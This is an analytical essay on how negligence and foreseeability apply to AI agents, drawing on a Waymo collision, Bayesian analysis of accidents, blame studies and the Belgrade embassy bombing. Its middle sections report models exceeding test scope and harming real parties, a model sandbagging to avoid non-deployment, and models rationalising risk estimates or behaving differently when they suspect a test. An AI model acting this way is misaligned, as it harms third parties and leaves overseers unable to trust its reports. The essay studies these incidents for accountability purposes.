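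Companies already behave in similar ways. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes published legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who email their supervisors about possible design flaws, because the emails may later help an opponent in court. It argues that, unless the law requires documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress records of danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, after an accident, firms and their insurers turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

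These incentives come from rules that judge people by what they knew, and they weaken if failing to find out is itself a fault. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes such a rule for companies that rely on AI systems for their knowledge. A company would be negligent if it invested too little in systems and testing to stay reasonably well informed about legally relevant risks. If it deliberately avoided a process that would have revealed the truth, that would count as willful blindness, a more serious fault. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes requiring developers to document their risk assessments and letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers, so that sparse documentation would itself look suspicious. This comparison would help little if documentation were sparse across the whole industry.

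### Handing the risky work to someone weaker

A strong agent can avoid fault without hiding its foresight by giving the dangerous work to an agent that can't foresee the danger. Suppose it gives a weak agent the 50 restarts that look dangerous and does the other 950 itself. It saves the 1,000 it would have spent on checks, and 5 jobs worth a total of 5,000 are lost. Neither agent is at fault if each is judged only by what it could foresee when it restarted the server.

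One correction is to judge the strong agent's decision to hand over the work, since it could foresee the danger then, but this fails if the deployer avoids strong agents altogether. Ben-Shahar and Porat see the same risk with employees, because a firm might prefer unskilled drivers if skilled ones had to take more care. They suggest courts could expect the level of skill a reasonable hiring policy would have produced, but admit such a policy would be very hard to define.

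The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has considered whether developing states owe less than rich ones when they sponsor mining on the deep seabed, outside any country's waters. A mining company needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must take appropriate measures to make the company follow the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion, the tribunal's seabed chamber concluded that developing states had the same general duties as rich ones. Otherwise, companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poor ones in the hope of lighter regulation. The chamber warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine the protection of the sea.

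The chamber accepted that sponsors' duty to take a precautionary approach could be stricter for developed states. This duty means acting on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. Its reason was that the mining regulations take the duty from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states apply it "according to their capabilities". The chamber added that the word "capabilities" refers only broadly and imprecisely to the differences between developed and developing states, and that the duty depends on the knowledge and technology a particular state has in the relevant field. But it held that the duty to follow best environmental practices does not vary with capability.

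A similar division would suit the server. Every agent would have to follow known good practice, such as listing the running jobs where the server's rules require it, and deployers could not avoid this duty by choosing a weaker agent. Only agents able to recognize subtler signs of danger would have to act on them. Deployers could still reduce their duties by avoiding strong agents, but much less than under a standard based only on each agent's own capability.

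A firm choosing an agent is in much the same position as a mining company choosing a sponsor, and the temptation is probably greater with AI because a firm can swap agents in seconds without setting up a foreign subsidiary. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The chamber was interpreting a treaty that did not specifically provide for easier general duties, and it warned about what companies might do without finding that they had done it. Developing states also have a claim to take part in seabed mining, which the treaty aims to promote, so excluding them would have been a real loss to them. A weak agent has no comparable claim to restart servers, and if it cannot do so safely, its deployer can give the work to another agent.

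The chamber also wanted developing states to receive help, including training, so that they could take part on an equal footing. Such help might be much easier to arrange between AI agents. A strong agent that had learned to recognize dangerous restarts could mark them for the others, and a weak agent that ignored the mark could no longer claim that it could not have known of the danger.

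## How to tell what an AI agent could have foreseen

If a dangerous restart carries a warning, there is little doubt that an agent could have known about the danger. Most agents get no such warning, so anyone judging what they could have foreseen has to look at the information they had and how they perform in similar situations. American investigators have been trying to make this judgment since January about a driverless taxi that hit a child.

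### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo taxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned the corner and struck a nine-year-old student. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, on the side away from the oncoming taxi, and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The taxi was going 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

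According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact. Waymo estimates from a computer model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it presents the difference as a safety benefit.

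Waymo's hypothetical human driver is already passing the school at 17 mph when the girl appears, so the comparison measures only reactions. If both drivers brake at 7 meters per second squared, the difference between hitting her at 14 mph and at 6 mph comes from starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, objects in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop. He points out that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones, even though young drivers have quicker reflexes.

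Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lower starting speed would have helped. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed *v* to speed *u* is proportional to *v*² − *u*². The taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² is 253, or about 15.9², so a car braking just as hard from 15.9 mph would have stopped in the same distance. The human in Waymo's model starts braking later and would have had to be going about 12 mph to stop in time.

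| Speed when the girl appears | With the taxi's reactions | With the modeled human's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | hits her at 11 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

(The table assumes that the child would have run out when the car was at the same spot, whatever its speed.) A person with ordinary reflexes who expected a child and slowed to 11 mph would have done better than the taxi. The taxi did well compared with a human driving at 17 mph, so by that comparison the collision looks like an accident. But the taxi was going too fast compared with Koopman's driver, who is much like the careful and competent driver of the British standard, and so it looks negligent.

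Koopman's comparison seems better for judging care, because Waymo's leaves out the disputed decision of how fast to pass the school. Driving 300 feet at 11 mph instead of 17 takes less than 7 seconds longer, so even a small chance of hitting a child would justify slowing down. The queue probably hid this girl until the last moment, but negligence requires only that someone could have expected that kind of accident. When it opened its investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) reported that there had been other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, during normal drop-off hours.

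Under an own-capability standard, it also matters whether the taxi's software could have connected those signs with the risk of a child running out. Its quick braking doesn't show that it could, because a system can detect a pedestrian in a fraction of a second and still be unable to anticipate one it cannot see. If the software could not make that connection, the car would have an excuse, but Waymo probably would not, since its engineers know that children may run into the road outside schools in the morning.

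Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. That record could be enough to clear the company if it were judged by its pooled accident rate, but it is weak evidence about one morning. Koopman expects people to compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics.

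Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March. NHTSA set out to examine whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution" and how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 9, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no result.

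### Logs and stated reasoning

Investigators can come close to returning an agent built on a language model to the moment before an accident, with no memory of what happened next, which is impossible with a human driver. They can read the log of what the agent received and did, run the same model again from any point in that log, or stop it there and ask it questions.

The log is the best evidence of what information an agent had. If it shows that the agent had a list of running jobs before it restarted the server, the agent cannot claim that it had no way of knowing about them. A log can also show that the agent was unsure. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Texas that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, although the red lights were flashing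 and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Because the car asked, it is hard to call the danger unforeseeable, but much of the blame shifts to the worker for giving the wrong answer.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning can be an unreliable record of what they foresaw. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It said the models seemed to have believed those systems were part of a simulation, because their reasoning regularly described them that way. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

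One of its experiments compared what a model wrote during an exercise with what it could recognize outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probably real. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognized signs of a real system in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

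So the model could recognize the evidence but mostly did not while it was working. The 79% probably overstates how obvious the truth was, because nobody had told the separate copies that there was no internet access. A careful agent that had been told this would have needed stronger evidence to conclude otherwise, but it would also have looked for that evidence. Anthropic called the model's assessment of its situation "negligent", partly because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

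### Replays of the same situation

A replay can show whether an agent's behavior was typical, which a single log cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a different incident, in which Mythos 5 took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of a test and affected real people. Someone who read only one of the other 34 logs would have thought the model behaved well.

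The number of replays matters if an agent claims that it could not have noticed a danger. Suppose an agent notices running jobs in one replay out of ten, on average. It would still miss them in 20 replays in a row 12% of the time, so 20 misses are weak evidence that it was unable to notice. The chance of 50 misses in a row is only 0.5%.

Investigators can also change the record before they rerun the model, to find out what information would have made a difference. In one experiment on the earlier incident, Anthropic added signs that the systems were real just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though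 in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. Better evidence short of certainty would therefore have improved the model's foresight without making it more careful, which weakens the excuse that it could not have known.

Replaying the situation with other models shows what a comparable agent would have done. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the harmful act in 83% of replays from one point in the UK test, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This suggests that similar agents could readily have shown restraint, which is useful for setting a common standard. It is weaker evidence of what Mythos 5 itself could foresee, since the other models may have understood the situation better or simply been more cautious.

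Foresight would be easier to test in the server case, because the outcomes of past restarts are known. An investigator could give an agent the records of 1,000 restarts, with everything recorded after each restart removed, and ask it to pick the 50 most dangerous. If 10 of the 1,000 destroyed a job, a random pick of 50 would include 0.5 of them on average. An agent that reliably found 5 could recognize the 10% risk, whatever it had claimed about its own restart.

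### Asking the model separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, investigated the incident in its own July 2026 test with replays and separate questions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and added information that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it what it was doing. The model often said, when asked, that going ahead would harm a real person, but it went ahead when left to continue.

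These answers do not prove that the model foresaw the harm while it was acting. A question about harm draws attention to something the model might never have considered, just as the pilot who skipped her checklist would have mentioned a crash only if someone had asked. The investigators had also added evidence to the situation they asked about. In the original test, the model had described the people it was affecting as simulated.

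The model's answers to separate questions are much better evidence of what it could have foreseen, because asking separately comes close to making it consider the matter. In the altered situation, the model had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it, so a standard based on its own capability does not excuse it.

A defender of the model could reply that answering a question and thinking to ask it are separate abilities. A server agent that can say which jobs a restart would destroy when someone asks may still be unable to think of them unprompted at the right moment. One way to test for this is to ask questions that hint less at the danger. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often answered "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet. If an agent recognizes a danger only when the question names it, the agent has some excuse for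 not thinking of it alone. Its deployer has less excuse, because the deployer could have included the question in the agent's instructions.

Even an explicit instruction can lose its effect as the agent works. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent with this weakness may be able to recite the rule about listing the running jobs and still restart the server without checking. It would be misleading to call that a lack of foresight. The remedy is to remind the agent of the rule when it is about to restart the server.

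If the agent recognizes the danger as it acts and continues anyway, it clearly foresaw the danger. Lawyers would call that recklessness, which is worse than negligence. The finding by the UK's AI safety institute does not establish whether this happened. The institute cautioned that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove a model's actions, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

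Questioning an agent separately can also support its excuse. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organization's system during an exercise. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it said 79% of the time that the system had been built for the exercise and 21% of the time that it was real but still part of the exercise. It never said that the system probably belonged to an unrelated third party. Its ignorance looks more genuine than Mythos 5's, although it might have learned the truth by checking.

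A model's answers are still testimony from an interested party, and they change with how it is questioned. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary way and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. On the server, where a check is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, a revision like that would turn an admission of negligence into a claim of accident. The first answer deserves more weight because the model gave it before being asked to justify its conduct.

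When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared for some other models but persisted for Mythos 5. An investigator should therefore ask several versions of a question and report all the results, since an investigator who chose one version after seeing the results could reach almost any verdict.

### Hindsight and the limits of tests

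People who know that harm occurred tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who heard the same evidence after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

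It is easy to make the same mistake about the Santa Monica collision. Many schools have a crossing guard and double-parked cars outside every morning, and usually nothing happens, but after a child has run out, the ones in Santa Monica look like warnings. Koopman's argument still holds because slowing down is such a small burden. It would be weaker if he had argued that the taxi should have expected this girl at this gap between two cars.

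Investigators can replay an AI agent's decision without revealing the outcome to the agent or to whoever judges it. A judge could read the log only up to the restart, estimate the risk, and then learn whether a job was lost. The investigators could mix in logs of harmless restarts so that the judge does not assume something went wrong. They would also have to use a fixed rule to choose where each log stops, because someone who knows the outcome will be tempted to stop at the most suspicious moment. The replay must use the same version of the model, because a newer one may be more capable or may have learned about the incident in training.

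General ability is a poor guide to foresight in a particular task. Waymo's cars react faster than people do but have still passed stopped school buses. Even in ordinary driving, they had 76% fewer crashes than humans in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to the insurance institute's study. Differences in police reporting may explain part of the gap. An agent that writes excellent software may know nothing about the traffic on a particular server. A fair test of foresight would use the same kind of restart, with the same information and time to think.

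A model may also underperform on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately answered chemistry questions wrong after reading that a high score could keep it from being deployed. An agent that would be excused for lacking foresight has a similar reason to fail a test of it. Success is therefore more informative than failure, because an agent that fails to pick out the dangerous restarts may be either unable or unwilling to do so.

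Good behavior in a test is also hard to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK institute saw one main limitation in its results, which was that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. If an agent checks for running jobs when it suspects a test, that shows it can foresee the danger, but not that it checks at other times.

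### Earlier incidents as notice

An earlier incident may be better evidence of foreseeability than any of these tests, because it happened before the harm in dispute. Lawyers call this notice. A defendant that knew, or should have known, of similar accidents will find it harder to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

In the server example, the weak agent could lose its excuse for not checking within 20 restarts. Suppose its 1% estimate comes from 100 past restarts, one of which destroyed a job. If one of the next 20 also destroys a job, the rate rises to 2 in 120, or 1.7%, and restarting without a check is still reasonable. If two do, the rate rises to 3 in 120, or 2.5%, which is above the 2% threshold. From then on the weak agent should check, even though it understands the server no better than before.

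Waymo has had this kind of notice about school buses. Blad (2026) reports that officials in Texas documented at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing a fix. The company recalled its software in December 2025, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Even if the first few violations surprised Waymo, it could not claim that the later ones did.

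Waymo had weaker notice of the Santa Monica collision. Blad groups it with concerns that school districts had already raised about the cars near school buses and crosswalks, so Waymo had reason to look closely at how the cars behaved around children. But failing to wait for a bus is a different mistake from driving too fast past a queue of cars. The more broadly someone describes the earlier incidents, the more foreseeable every later one becomes, and "trouble near schools" may be too broad to count as notice of this accident.

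Notice of a risk also works differently for AI agents than for people. A driver usually remembers an accident, but the copy of an agent that destroys a job may keep no memory of it, while its developer can pass the lesson to every other copy at once. The developer is therefore the first to lose the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable, and the agents lose it when the lesson reaches them.

Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents it described in September when it designed its pre-release tests, though it had reported milder forms of the same behavior before. It has since added tests for them, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors could now easily call a similar incident unforeseeable. It is harder to judge whether the first failure of a new kind was foreseeable, because there is no record of earlier ones. According to Help Net Security, the UK institute regards how to find such failures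 in advance as an urgent and open technical question.

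## Why a capable agent's accident is harder to believe

When one agent restarts a shared server and another loses a job, the second agent may be unable to read the first agent's log or rerun its decision. It may know only that its job is gone and that a capable agent restarted the server. It may then suspect that the loss was not an accident, reasoning that such a capable agent does not have accidents. This suspicion has a sound statistical basis, but it justifies less than the second agent might think.

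### What one accident reveals

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Here the evidence is that an agent did harm, and the probability to revise is that it was careless:

P(careless | harm) = P(careless) × P(harm | careless) / [P(careless) × P(harm | careless) + P(careful) × P(harm | careful)].

Suppose 10% of agents are careless, whatever their capability. A weak agent causes harm in 5% of its tasks if it is careful and 10% if it is careless. After it causes harm, the probability that it was careless is 0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 18%. A strong agent causes harm in 0.1% of its tasks if it is careful and 5% if it is careless. By the same calculation, the probability that it was careless after it causes harm is 85%.

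The table shows how much harm to expect if 100,000 agents of each type do one task each.

| Agents | Harms by careless agents | Harms by careful agents | Chance that an agent that did harm was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 10% careless | 1,000 | 4,500 | 18% |
| Strong, 10% careless | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| Strong, 1% careless | 50 | 99 | 34% |

Capable agents rarely cause harm when they are careful, so most of the harm they do cause comes from carelessness. Less capable agents often cause harm even when they are careful, so an accident by one is only slight evidence that it was careless.

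This does not mean that strong agents are more careless. The first two rows assume that strong and weak agents are equally careless, and the strong agents do about a ninth as much harm. Even a careless strong agent does harm no more often than a careful weak one. If carelessness is a lasting trait, a strong agent's first accident should raise the expected chance of harm in its next task from 0.6% to 4.3%, while a weak agent's accident raises it only from 5.5% to 5.9%. The victim has good reason to trust the strong agent much less than before, but would still be safer with it than with a weak agent that had never had an accident.

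The 85% also depends on how common carelessness is among strong agents. If only 1% are careless, most of those that do harm were careful. At about 2%, a strong agent that does harm is equally likely to have been careful or careless, so a victim that knows the agent's skill but not its habits cannot tell which is more likely. The 85% also falls to 36% if strong agents get the hardest tasks and even careful ones do harm in 1% of them.

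Capability also doesn't always make the excuse less believable, because an accident is suspicious only when care would nearly always have prevented it. In the earlier server example, the strong agent still destroys 5 jobs in 1,000 restarts when it makes all the checks it should, and 10 when it makes none. Carelessness only doubles the rate, as it does for the weak agent here, so a lost job raises the probability that the strong agent was careless from 10% to just 18%. If the agent learned to catch 9 of the 10 endangered jobs when it checked, a lost job would raise that probability to 53%.

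Carelessness is also very different from malice. Suppose that, in addition, one agent in 10,000 means to do harm and always succeeds. That adds 10 harms to each of the first two rows. Sabotage would then account for 1.7% of the harm done by strong agents and 0.2% of the harm done by weak ones. A victim should suspect a strong agent of sabotage about nine times as much as a weak one, but sabotage is unlikely in both cases.

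### When the accident itself is evidence of negligence

Courts make a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, traces it to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. A jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence", and the defendant may try to show that it took care.

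Kaye thinks this wording can lead to a mistake. In one Oregon case, a patient's face was partly paralyzed after ear surgery, and an expert testified that this did not ordinarily happen when surgeons took care. The court thought the testimony was enough to support an inference of negligence. But an injury can be just as rare when surgeons are careless, in which case it is not evidence of carelessness. In Kaye's example, 10% of surgeons are negligent. They injure 90% of their patients in a dangerous operation, while careful surgeons injure 80%. An injury then raises the probability of negligence only from 10% to 11%. Negligence would be the more likely explanation only if negligent surgeons injured patients more than nine times as often as careful ones.

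A party's silence can also be evidence. Kaye argues that the inference of carelessness is stronger when a defendant has better access to the facts and offers no evidence that it was careful. Suppose careful agents share their logs after an accident 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. If a weak agent refuses to share its logs, the probability that it was careless rises from 18% to 61%. The victim's silence can have the opposite effect. If the victim could have read the log and still cannot identify a lapse, the defendant may not have been careless.

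*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) gives the most direct account of why capability matters. It compares two American cases, one about a commercial plane that disappeared in normal weather while flying from Alaska to Seattle, and the other about a crab boat that disappeared in good weather. Nobody knew what had happened to either, but the court let the jury infer negligence only for the plane.

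Grady argues that safety equipment removes many of the hazards that could destroy a plane without anyone being at fault, but most of it works only if people keep using it properly. A pilot has to watch the radar and a mechanic has to check the altimeter for every flight, and each time they might forget. Grady calls such an inadvertent lapse a compliance error. A crab boat has less equipment to neglect and more ways to sink through bad luck. Paradoxically, accidents are therefore the strongest evidence of negligence where there is the most safety equipment. Grady thinks a nuclear meltdown would be an exceptionally strong case for negligence.

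A strong AI agent resembles the airliner if its safety depends on checks it has to remember to make. The comparison no longer holds if the server runs those checks automatically before every restart, because no agent can then forget them. Most of the jobs still lost will be ones the checks could not have saved.

Grady's account also makes an inference of negligence weaker evidence of character, because careful people make compliance errors too. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make an error every two miles and have a collision every 61,000 miles. Courts usually treat each lapse as negligence because they cannot tell a good driver's rare lapse from a bad driver's usual one. If "careless" means only that the strong agent missed a check on this occasion, the 85% may be enough to make its deployer pay for the job, but it gives little reason to expect another miss. The victim would need evidence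 of a lasting trait to justify no longer working with the agent.

### Blame for skilled players

People tend to blame the skilled more for failure, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado (2011) asked 52 participants to judge two-player teams in a darts game. A team won if at least one player hit the center. Participants first saw 20 practice throws by each player. Skilled players hit the center 75% of the time and unskilled players 30%. Participants then saw the throws that counted and rated each player's blame for a loss, or credit for a win, from 0 to 10.

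Skilled players received an average blame rating of 6.40 and unskilled players 5.69. Credit for wins was nearly the same, at 6.13 and 6.05, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants disagreed about blame, with 29 blaming skilled players more, 19 blaming them less, and 4 blaming both equally. Where the dart landed made slightly more difference than skill did. Players who hit the outer ring received an average of 6.53 and those who hit the middle ring 5.55.

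Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado think that participants found it easier to imagine a skilled player hitting the center, and that people imagine better outcomes after a loss more readily than worse ones after a win. Under this explanation, nobody has to suspect the skilled player of carelessness, so a strong agent could face extra blame even from a victim that fully believed its excuse.

A later model, from Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues' *Lucky or clever?* (2018), is closer to Bayes' rule. In it, blame for a bad outcome depends partly on how much the action lowers people's expectations of whoever did it. The model closely matched participants' judgments in three experiments. With the numbers above, it seems to predict more blame for the strong agent, because one accident raises the strong agent's expected rate of harm sevenfold and the weak agent's by less than a tenth.

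The darts experiment is only indirect evidence about accidents. It concerned missed shots, which hurt nobody and broke no rule, and a player who hits the center 75% of the time will miss one throw in four while trying hard. The judges also had no stake in the game. Skill might have a larger effect in ordinary life, because the experiment had skilled and unskilled players miss equally often in the game, and Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado suspect this led some participants to disregard skill.

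### Blame for AI systems

A November 2026 study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 ordinary Americans to act as jurors in cases involving AI. Each participant received two of four scenarios. In one, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned some legal rules about compensation and divided it a third time.

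In the first round, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one scenario. The AI received some fault in 25% of all verdicts and in 37% of those about the deleted data. When participants could no longer blame the AI, its share often went to someone other than the deployer. One participant had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI as an option, the participant lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

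Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. It occurred in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, measured against a baseline in which the deployer absorbs the AI's whole share. Much of that may be arithmetic, since removing one party leaves more blame for everyone else. Leakage occurred in 27% of 95 verdicts when the baseline instead had all the remaining shares grow in proportion.

The legal rules in the third round made little difference to the verdicts. Under some rules, a single percentage point of fault could decide a large payment, for example by denying compensation to a victim who was 50% at fault. After participants learned where such a threshold was, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of it.

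The study has some bearing on capability, because participants also judged whether each person or company had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these attributes received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. But this measure combines capacity with obligation and excludes the AI.

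In the other study, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments, the first with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. They told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and asked them to rate each party from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, a user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38.

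The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Foreseeability: AI | Foreseeability: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user told it to hack | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| To hack, in order to make money | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| To seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

The AI carried out the hack in every version, yet participants thought it was better able to foresee the outcome when it had chosen the method. People may therefore credit an agent with foresight because it acted freely, even when they have learned nothing about its ability to predict.

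The remaining experiments changed which agents were involved. A human who chose to hack after an AI asked for money received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. When the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, participants blamed the tool more than the model if the user had asked only for money.

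Neither study varied the AI's capability. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker systems in the same scenario, and Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy but not its effectiveness. Participants mentioned capability in only 6% of their explanations in the first experiment. The hacking was also deliberate, so participants did not have to judge whether it was an accident. It remains untested whether people find a strong AI's accident harder to believe than an identical accident by a weak one and, if so, whether they distinguish carelessness from intent. The participants were also human, and an AI agent might judge differently. A direct test would keep the lost job and the log the same, change only the agent's past record, and measure judgments of carelessness, intent and blame separately.

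### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

States have had the same kind of dispute. On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 other people.

*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) gives the American explanation. It is the text of a presentation that Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, gave in Beijing in June 1999. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 meters from the embassy. An intelligence officer had the street address of the headquarters but no coordinates. The officer estimated the location by wrongly assuming that buildings on parallel streets had matching numbers, and arrived at the embassy's location instead. American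 databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so a check for protected buildings found nothing. Later reviews checked the coordinates against the same faulty data.

Some American employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement agency, but he didn't suspect that it was an embassy. He was still trying to check when the bombs fell. Pickering said the reviewers had trusted the location partly because so many earlier ones had been correct. The system's record was a reason to expect few errors, but it also made people less likely to look for them.

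China did not believe that the United States had bombed its embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections. The United States could not have failed to know where the embassy was, and everything indicated that it knew the layout of the foreign missions in Belgrade. It made no sense to locate a bombing target by a method meant for soldiers in the field. American databases were updated frequently and kept targets separate from protected sites. And it was inconceivable that the reviews had missed the mistake.

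All five are arguments from capability. The first two are good evidence that the United States could have avoided the bombing, and Pickering conceded much of this, since the embassy's address was in the phone book. They are weaker evidence that the people who chose the target knew what it was, because a large organization often fails to use what some of its members know. The objection to the method is fair, but Pickering also called it totally inappropriate for precision targeting. The databases and reviews are the kind of safeguard Grady describes, which fails when someone forgets to maintain it. Nobody had entered the new address, although American diplomats had visited the building.

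The accuracy of the bombs made the dispute harder to settle. A less capable air force could have said that its bombs had missed. These bombs hit the building the Americans had aimed at, so someone had selected it, either by mistake or on purpose. They would have hit the embassy in either case, so the explosion could not help anyone decide between the two. People had to judge by how likely each explanation had seemed beforehand and by records that the United States controlled.

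If the American account is true, the bombing was negligent rather than a blameless accident. Deputy Secretary of Defense Hamre (1999) acknowledged in his testimony, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, that the United States could have avoided the bombing "knowing what we now know". He conceded too little, because the correct address was available at the time. China suspected something worse than negligence. It rejected the claim that the bombing was a mistake and demanded severe punishment for the perpetrators, having already suspended human rights talks with the United States.

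The two governments nevertheless agreed in July 1999 that the United States would pay $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. The United States called this a humanitarian payment, while the Chinese foreign ministry called it compensation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia* reports concern that others might see it as compensation and make similar claims. In December, the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that rioters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*.

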